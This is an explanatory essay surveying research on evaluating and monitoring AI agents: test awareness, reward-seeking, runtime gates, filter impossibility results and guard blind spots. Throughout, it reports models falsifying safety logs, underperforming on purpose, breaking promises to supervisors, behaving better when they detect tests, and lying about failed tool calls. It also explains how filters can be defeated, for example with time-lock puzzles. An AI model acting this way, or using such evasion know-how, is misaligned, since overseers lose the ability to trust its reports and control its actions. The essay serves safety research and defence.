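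This works without anyone knowing the right answer, because the clean reply serves as the standard. The paper's title gives the main finding, that the method helps against jailbreaks as well as sycophancy. Jailbreaks fit the same pattern because many of them wrap a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly.

These results support the prediction that a pairwise property is trainable when the grader is given both runs. Someone has to arrange the two runs, but they can do it before release, and the finished model then answers one prompt at a time without a comparison. The prediction also has a second part, which rests on an argument rather than an experiment: adding examples that each look fine should leave the fault roughly unchanged. If the training data contains polite rejections for women and polite invitations for equally qualified men, every letter is a good example by itself,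 but imitating them will still teach the bias.

The same method should work for rule D. Trainers could remove the name from a file, let the assistant decide, and train it to reach that decision whatever name they put back. This is an extrapolation, because the two papers study sycophancy and attacks on models, not hiring. A file can also reveal an applicant's sex through the name of a school or a period of maternity leave, so changing the name alone would leave much of the bias in place. The decision made without the name may itself be unfair, for instance to people without degrees, and training would copy that too. For sycophancy, trainers also have to separate opinions from evidence. If the user quotes a clause that the assistant overlooked, the answer ought to change, but a model that had learned to ignore everything users add would keep its original answer.

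### Describing a better grader

Consistency training assumes that the model's clean answer is good enough to copy. Evaluation Conditioned Training (ECT) is meant for cases where developers have only flawed examples or flawed graders. They label each training example with a description of how they are grading it. When the model is in use, they give it a label describing a better grader than any they had. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments on ECT.

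One experiment used about 1,900 news articles with four political slants, from strongly left to strongly right. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to write them from prompts that asked for an unbiased article and included a label naming the evaluator's slant. At test time the label described an unbiased evaluator, which the model had never seen in training. Its articles scored 54% lower for bias than those of a model trained without labels, and 42% lower than those of a model trained with random labels. An AI judge failed 27% of the articles from the model trained without labels on objectivity, and none of the ECT model's. However, the original model had passed 97.5% of the time before any training on slanted articles. The researchers accept that ECT was recovering an ability that the other training had destroyed.

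In the other experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and accepting it earned s points, with s varying between 0.5 and 1.5, so flattery earned more than honesty whenever s was above 1. The label gave s as a "suggestibility level", which never fell below about 33% in training. With the level set to 0% at test time, the model accepted fewer wrong answers than models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. Lowering the level brought sycophancy close to zero, but it rose slightly again near 0% for reasons the researchers could not identify. The result depended on a lot of tuning, including putting the label in bold.

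These demonstrations on toy tasks show that a model can learn to adjust its behaviour to a description of its grader. ECT makes good use of this, but the same sensitivity is a problem if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is grading it.

### When one of the two runs is a test

The corresponding rule for tests would require the model to behave the same way in two runs that differ only in whether someone is testing it. A developer can write both prompts of a sycophancy pair but cannot stage real use, because any run they arrange for the comparison is a test.

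A partial substitute is to change what the prompt says about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The work took a few days and is described as very tentative. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt had an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 shows only when its two rates are compared, and it was measured in just one environment.

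The best-known attempt to train against such hidden misconduct is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. According to a news report in The Decoder, the training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as OpenAI's o3 from around 13% to 0.4%.

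The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), explains that covert behaviour rose when this awareness was removed and fell when it was added. Hobbhahn also notes that some of the alignment training at least doubled the awareness. Some of the drop in covert behaviour from 13% to 0.4% may therefore come from models recognising more of the tests.

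Models can pick up test awareness without any training on alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story.

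Later training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a scenario where the model can falsify safety logs to avoid a penalty, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capabilities training and the release of o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or to keep its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. In a scenario where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

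### What a low rate is evidence for

In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that, because Astra showed this awareness and testing lasted only three days, the low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

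Even if Astra mentioned the evaluation in half of the labelling runs and every falsification occurred in the other half, the rate in that half would be only about 0.34%. The awareness that Astra wrote down therefore cannot by itself account for the drop, so the worry must be about awareness that it did not write down. There is some evidence that this happens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

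Test awareness does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what an agent does when it meets a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false aim made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the aim wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

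This result counts against the prediction that a generator under suspicion will behave better in tests it can recognise than in real use. At least in these tests, the models seem to have misunderstood what the testers wanted. It is also compatible with the change in Fable 5.2, because the line peralice added stated that the test was about behaviour, not only that there was a test. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it believes a grader wants than on whether it notices the grader.

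### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, tested this idea. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot measure this because, if the grader rewards honesty, a model disposed to be honest and one disposed to seek the grader's approval will both be honest.

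The researchers therefore taught two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained each copy to predict the text of one set. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or suspect a test.

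Naming two parties with opposite wishes also mattered because, in early trials that named only one, models assumed that others shared its preferences. A model that had read only that the grader liked a certain coding style might have adopted that style to please users.

Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and afterwards faced a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from capabilities training and before any safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

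| Version of o3 | Copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Copy taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the gap also widened from the early version to the late one in the scenario about falsifying logs. Another 14 coding tests used documents describing preferences about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

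Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It also gave a score of 86 points to a model that others had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The absolute rates warrant some caution, because training on so many documents about honesty seems to have made the models more honest in general. Both copies of the early version broke their promise far less often than the same version had before that training. All the tests involved coding or similar agent work, so a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked.

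Such training may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as a model that shares the developer's aims, so training has nothing to penalise. More varied scenarios don't help if the model keeps guessing correctly. Consistency training has the same weakness. A model could treat Maria and Martin alike because it expects someone to compare the letters, and stop doing so once it concludes that nobody will.

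### Bringing tests closer to real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists fixed tests for known risks, observation of models during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to expose misalignment. Its discussion of the fixed tests covers test awareness and whether the results hold outside the laboratory.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one observation method, simulated deployment. Developers take real conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, keep the opening fixed and let the new model continue. Because the openings come from real users, they should contain fewer signs of a test than an invented dilemma. This is about as close as a developer can come, before release, to the deployed run needed for the comparison. But the conversations cover only what people have already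 asked a model to do, and an older model had fewer abilities to misuse.

Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) instead tested Gemini models on coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, though they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. They rarely showed signs of recognising a test, which makes the absence of unprompted scheming better evidence than a similar result from a model that keeps remarking on the evaluation.

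### Situations that nobody can rehearse

Suppose a future agent runs a firm's entire computer system, including the software that monitors the agent. The firm wants to know whether the agent would disable the monitoring if it could get away with it. A direct test would have to give the agent a real chance to succeed, and if the agent took it, the firm might not be able to regain control. The firm could safely stage the opportunity instead, but that would show only how the agent behaves in staged tests.

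The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most fundamental problem in controlling what advanced AI systems are motivated to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI may face into safe inputs, where it could not succeed in going rogue, and dangerous inputs, where it could. Developers can test only on safe inputs, so their confidence about dangerous ones has to rest on generalisation. He breaks the task into four steps:

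1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure that it is not faking, that is, behaving well there in order to mislead people about what it would do on dangerous inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises between safe inputs until there is good reason to expect the same conduct on dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

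Carlsmith gives several reasons to think this could work. If the AI is not faking, it is not trying to hide how its behaviour will change, so the remaining problem is closer to an ordinary scientific one. Developers can also study similar changes safely, for example by comparing an agent's conduct before and after they expand its access to unimportant systems, and learn what tends to break. They can run in-depth behavioural experiments on AI systems, with other AI systems doing much of the work. They can also look for evidence inside the model, or build agents from parts whose interactions people can follow.

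Carlsmith does not present this as a solution. He thinks the first three steps all need significant scientific progress, and that the available methods for the second, preventing faking, could easily fail. The results on reward-seeking bear most directly on that step. A model like the late version of o3 could follow instructions on every safe input because it expected a grader to reward this, which would be weak evidence of how it would act where it expected no grader. Yet the experiment that revealed this tendency used only safe inputs, and it measured something that a plain test of honesty would have missed. This gives some support to Carlsmith's hope that careful comparisons can replace the test that nobody can run.

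Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model's attempts to subvert its developers' control: training gave the model no incentive to make such attempts, strong tests found no tendency towards them, none occurred while the company used the model internally, and reasoning aimed at subversion would be detected. Training records and tests bear on the first two claims before release. To support the claim about internal use, the developer also has to monitor the model while it works.

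## What can an external checker guarantee whatever the generator does?

Monitoring a model at work, unlike testing it, can provide a guarantee about the whole system that doesn't depend on the model. A payments tool can enforce rule B, the daily cap of 1,000, whether the office assistant is honest, careless or scheming. Computer scientists worked out which rules allow such a guarantee long before language-model agents existed.

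### Stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be identified from a finite initial part of the run.

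The monitor has access only to the steps of one run, so it can enforce only rules that a single run can break. This excludes rule D, on treating like applicants alike. The monitor also has no access to later steps, so it must stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if those steps would have put things right. Finally, it must stop every bad run after finitely many steps. The proof shows that any rule that fits these limits is a safety property.

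A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must be able to prevent the bad event. For example, "Answer every request within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the assistant, because the ten minutes will pass anyway.

A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of one it cannot enforce. For rule D, it could end the run whenever the assistant opens a document that shows the applicant's name. If the name cannot reach the assistant any other way, it cannot affect the decision. But the monitor would also end runs in which the assistant would have ignored the name. Schneider notes the extreme case, in which a policy satisfies every safety rule but is useless because it permits no runs.

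Monitors of this kind combine easily. If one monitor enforces rule B and another enforces rule C, which forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, running them together enforces both rules.

### Holding an action back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without ending the run and insert actions of its own. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the liveness property "every payment is eventually confirmed". It holds each payment back until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment.

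The method fails if the payment cannot wait. For example, if the confirmation is a receipt that the bank issues after the money has moved, holding the payment back prevents the receipt from ever arriving. Ray uses the same rule to show what a checker loses when it must decide on each irreversible action as the agent proposes it. If the checker allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it could stop a payment that would have been confirmed.

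Rewording the rule can make it easier to enforce. "Get the manager's approval before paying" is a safety property that a checker can enforce at the moment of payment. A checker can also partly enforce "Confirm each payment within ten actions". Once nine actions have passed without a confirmation, it blocks everything except confirming, but it can't stop the assistant from doing nothing.

### The gate for rule B

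Ray calls such a checker a gate. It receives each proposed action before the action takes effect, along with the record of actions already carried out, and it allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. A good gate has two qualities:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions carried out never break the rule.
- **Transparency:** if everything the agent proposes obeys the rule, the gate changes nothing.

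A gate can be sound simply by blocking everything, or transparent by allowing everything. Ray's Theorem 1 states when a gate with exact tests can be both. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate's memory must be able to track whether the run so far is still acceptable.

For rule B, the memory holds the day's total. With 900 already spent, the gate blocks a payment of 150, because the total would reach 1,050, and leaves the record at 900. It then allows a payment of 100, which brings the total to the limit of 1,000, and blocks all further payments until a trusted clock starts a new day. The code has to reject negative amounts, or a "payment" of −500 would make room for more spending. It also has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the gate could compare two simultaneous payments of 100 with the same total of 900 and allow both.

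This construction is half of the proof, since a gate that tracks the state of the run can block exactly the steps that would break the rule. The other half shows that no gate can do the same for a rule that isn't a safety property. Some run breaks such a rule even though every opening part of the run could have continued acceptably. For the confirmation rule, one such run is a payment followed by ordinary work forever. If the agent proposes that run one step at a time, the gate's record at each step matches the start of some acceptable run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the step. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule. The same problem arises if the gate makes its decisions at random.

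The argument works only if soundness covers the whole run. Ray's formal definition counts only violations that can be proved from a finite initial part of the run, so by that definition a gate that allowed everything would be sound for the confirmation rule.

A gate can be easy to run even when its rules are hard to analyse. A firm with hundreds of rules might want software to determine whether they can ever block anything, as a basic check for mistakes. Ray proves that no software can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so always answering would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

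The analysis becomes possible if counters only go up and the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers. Once a counter passes its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the software has finitely many cases to examine. Rules B and C meet these conditions, but a budget that refunds can replenish does not, although a gate could still enforce it.

### When the gate relies on a judge

For a rule with no exact test, such as the ban on mailing personal data to strangers, the gate needs a judge that scores each email and a threshold above which the gate blocks the email. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. Ray applies a standard statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that for any given evidence and miss rate there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate. Combining judges that use the same evidence cannot beat that limit, because only better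 evidence can lower it.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the harmless instructions when its threshold was set to miss fewer than 10% of the harmful ones. When the target was 5%, the procedure for setting thresholds made every judge block every instruction. This second result is weak evidence about the judges, because the procedure needs at least 19 harmful instructions to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a perfect judge, and only about half of the 35 were available for setting the threshold.

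False alarms that are rare at each step add up over a run. If a judge wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 64% of harmless 50-step runs (1 − 0.98^50). The table gives the share of harmless runs interrupted at several error rates.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
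| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent. If it always wrongly flags the same harmless command, its false alarms cluster in the runs that use that command, so it interrupts fewer runs than it would if it made independent errors at the same rate.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when a gate combines evidence of harm, because the assumption can understate the risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent wants to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and the other a 25% chance. A gate that tests each message against a 50% threshold allows both. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if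 they are not.

Their method calculates an upper limit on the total risk that holds however the classifiers' errors are related, and blocks the action if that limit is too high. An exact calculation can take exponentially long, so they use a faster one that can only overestimate the risk. It may block more harmless actions, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would have blocked. Over a long run, small risks can add up until the method blocks harmless actions. For example, fifty messages with a 2% risk each have a worst-case total of 100%. The method also assumes that attackers cannot change the classifiers' error rates.

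A gate's scores on recorded runs do not show how it will perform in use, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray reran an agent through 949 attacked tasks with different gates. A gate using a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked more than three-quarters of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A gate using a 7-billion-parameter judge intervened in 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without this gate, but 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking can lead to new attacks, although chance differences between runs may explain some of the 22.

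### Proofs that cover every output

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves guarantees about the framework that turns a model's outputs into actions, without placing any conditions on the model. The proof treats the model as a procedure that can return any action the framework accepts, in any order, and shows that no sequence of such actions leads to a forbidden effect.

This proof, like those Kang and Kim describe, relies on a property that every step preserves. For rule B, the property is that the day's total is within the cap. The total starts at 0, the gate carries out a payment only if the new total would be within the cap, and a blocked payment leaves the total unchanged.

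Moon and Varshney applied this kind of reasoning to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. They proved that an agent using it can read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. They first proved that a simple model of the framework is safe for every sequence of actions, then that each step of the detailed program matches a step of the model. The proof checker Dafny verified each path through the program in under three seconds.

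Like any such check, the framework controls only the effects that pass through it, so the proof does not cover a network connection that the agent opens outside it. Users also have to trust the proof checker, the compiler and the small piece of code that converts the model's text into an action. Proving that the agent takes only permitted actions also does little to limit it if "run any shell command" is one of them.

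A proof can also succeed because the rule has nothing to apply to. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications. Sometimes the policy template did not fit the program, and a model that could see the program's code then left the relevant record blank. This made "Every recorded action is permitted" true because no actions were recorded. The specification passed all three of their automatic quality checks, so someone still has to confirm that a proved rule is the intended one.

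### Retries and replaced models

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that can make mistakes, mainly for control systems such as robots. It begins with a common error, which is to overlook how the chance of a failure grows with repeated proposals. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent. If a generator proposes ten unsafe actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. With 50 proposals, it is 92%. This can happen even if the generator isn't malicious, because many agents try again after a refusal.

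Their solution is to calculate a whole set of permitted actions and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe one. If that chance is 1% at some step, no generator can have more than a 1% chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal there, even if it can inspect the set and pick the worst member. If the generator proposes anything outside the set, a separately tested fallback takes over. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of a violation during the whole run is at most:

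Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

- Γ is the chance that the true situation ever falls outside the range the gate considers possible.
- εₜ is the chance of an error in calculating the permitted set at step t.
- η is the remaining risk in the system's design, including the fallback.

If fixed code calculates the set correctly, every εₜ is zero. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the limit for the whole run is 1.1%, even if the developer replaces the model halfway through.

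A worse generator therefore makes the system less useful, but not less safe. Suppose the assistant has spent 900 and should pay a bill for 100, but a poor model keeps proposing 150. The gate blocks each payment because it would exceed the cap, and the bill goes unpaid. The cap would also hold against a model that was trying to overspend, as long as the model had no other way to pay. The gate also must not rely on the model's assurances. If it skips a check whenever the model reports high confidence, the model can bypass the check by always doing so.

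The fallback also has to be safe. To stay within the spending cap, the assistant only has to stop paying, but a robot arm carrying a heavy load may need a carefully designed way to stop.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for gates with incomplete information. Suppose an email is forbidden in one situation and permitted in another. Let α be the chance that the gate allows it when it is forbidden, and β the chance that it blocks it when it is permitted. Let δ measure how different the gate's evidence is in the two situations, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if the gate can always distinguish them. Then:

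α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the user revokes access by telephone and nobody records the call, the gate has no information to distinguish forbidden emails from permitted ones, so δ is 0. Any gate that allows at most 1% of forbidden emails must then block at least 99% of permitted ones. It can still allow actions that are safe whether or not the user has revoked access, such as saving a draft.

### How two systems performed

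VIGIL enforces rules written in agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A language model translates each rule into logic, and a solver checks the whole run against it. *VIGIL* reports that, in tests on 152 runs, the system caught 69 of 72 violations (95.8%) and flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs (10%). A language model that read the whole run caught only 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec, which checks each action when the agent proposes it, caught 34, with 12 false alarms. All three performed almost equally well on another benchmark, where most violations showed in a single action, which is consistent with VIGIL's advantage coming from checking the whole run.

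VIGIL's errors came from the record of the agent's actions and the translation of rules into logic. It missed violations inside scripts because it recorded only the call that started each script. In one case, a script deleted a file without first checking the archive that was supposed to preserve it. Some false alarms came from mistranslated rules. One rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single appointment. On 216 runs of published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34.

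*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses hidden steps by executing each command before deciding whether to accept it. The system runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It saves the changes and releases the traffic only if the policy permits them. Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. If an agent copies a secret inventory into an ordinary report, Tether marks the report as secret and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy.

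The researchers tested Tether on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks and compared it with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

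The comparison favours Tether because it covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. The researchers excluded runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can detect and block but cannot analyse in detail. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the perfect score does not show how well the policy would work elsewhere.

Most of the false alarms were understandable. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention. Another 17 involved secret files, for example when an agent searched the whole disk and opened them along the way. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used their contents, so it treats them as used. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for every attack.

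Sistla and colleagues proved that their policy has seven security properties, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proof covers abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which separate code infers from operating-system requests. They tested that code but did not prove it correct. When they had a model attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because the code did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After they fixed such gaps, the success rate fell to zero, although the test covered only ten tasks.

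### Harm in permitted text

Some attacks break none of the rules that Tether enforces. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a subtle flaw to it, and the operating system records an ordinary file write. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other could be judged only by reading the content. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee, because their proofs cover what an action does but not what its text means.

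The office assistant could obey rules B and C and still cause harm this way. It might pay an approved supplier 100, well within the cap, and then email the accounts department a false explanation of what the payment was for. The gate can confirm that the assistant was allowed to send the email, but it has no exact test for whether the explanation is true.

A judge that reads the text brings back misses and false alarms, so the guarantee holds only when the judge is right. There are also proofs that no filter can reliably detect every harmful meaning. A firm can narrow the gap by allowing less free text. If the assistant may send only fixed templates, with amounts and dates copied from the ledger, ordinary code can check every message in full, but the assistant can no longer answer a customer's unusual question.

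## When do external checkers fail?

An external judge that reads the office assistant's emails for false explanations can fail if it has too little computing power, encounters a kind of harm that was missing from its training, or makes the same mistakes as the generator. It can also fail because it isn't running where the harm occurs. Developers can also make it unreliable by training the generator to satisfy it.

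### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter normally uses far less computation than the model it guards, because a larger one would make every reply slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can defeat a filter completely. Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns filters that read prompts before the model does. It makes four assumptions:

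- Some prompts make the model produce harmful outputs, and nobody can rely on the model to refuse them.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal.
- The filter's designers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights in use and runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

The filter must also let through nearly all innocent prompts. Under these conditions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can tell apart from it, and a model that acts on those harmful prompts.

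A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can lock quickly but that takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the proof starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results to get 60, divide 2^10 (1,024) by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4, which is also 16. This shortcut saves little work here, but it still takes only moments with a billion squarings and primes hundreds of digits long. Without the primes, nobody knows a faster way than doing the squarings one after another.

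In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in word choices that would otherwise be random. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from one with ordinary variation in wording. Ball and colleagues prove that even much more powerful filters fail if the model secretly cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a key.

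A filter that also reads the reply has more information, but Theorem 4 gives a similar limit. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The measure of harm represents an output's effects in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. In the proof, the harm depends on a puzzle that would take exponentially long to solve. Ball and colleagues suggest a more realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client.

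They conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. A filter weaker than the model will miss things, and a trusted filter as capable as the model could replace it. A separate filter can still be useful in some cases, because checking can be much easier than generating. For example, it is easier to check that a list of invoices adds up to a given sum than to find such a list. A trusted model that is poor at the work may therefore still be a good judge of it.

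The theorems prove that some models defeat every filter of a certain kind, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. They also cite evidence that current models sometimes behave differently in training and in use. That evidence makes deception by a model more plausible, but it does not involve anything like a locked message. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every model, but they do not establish a failure rate for any particular one. They also do not apply to probes, which have access to the model's activations.

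They also don't contradict the proofs about payment gates and agent frameworks. Those proofs cover typed actions, which have a fixed format such as a recipient and an amount. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to judge. A short program can judge whether a payment breaks rule B, the daily cap of 1,000, but the definition of harm in Theorem 4 is built around a puzzle that no efficient program can solve. If the model from that theorem ran the office assistant, the gate would block any payment that broke the cap, whatever message the payment concealed. The model might still conceal information in its choice among permitted payments, which the proof about the cap does not cover.

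In practice, judges are more often weak because the evidence is subtle and plentiful. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study of AI models that read agents' logs. GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking but missed some subtle cases. Auditors caught 71% to 81% of synthetic cases in which an agent had deliberately underperformed. But there were about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so a human reviewer would find nothing wrong in about three out of five alerts.

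### Harm that was missing from the training data

A checker trained on examples may miss a new kind of harm. This is hard to test with commercial guard models, because their developers have already trained them on most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misconduct. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether a guard detects those seven kinds.

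The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The researchers set each threshold so that the guard flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Type of misconduct | One guard | Five guards together | One guard with two novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
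| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 89.7% |

The guard caught most attempts to control the user but almost no lies about tool calls. In the training data, every tool call had succeeded and every conversation containing one was safe, so the guard had apparently learned that tool calls are harmless. When a call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked, the guard let the false claim through.

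The novelty detectors do not judge whether a conversation is safe, only whether it resembles the training data. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations finds the text improbable. The other measures how far the guard's activations are from their usual values on safe conversations:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new conversation's activations, x, are from their average over the safe conversations, μ, relative to how much they normally vary, separately and together, which Σ describes. If a single activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

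Feng and colleagues added the novelty scores to the guard's own score, weighting them as heavily as they could without reducing the share of familiar misconduct caught. They report that this raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%, including the familiar conversations. For the seven unfamiliar types alone, the figures in the table average about 31% for the guard and 39% for the combination.

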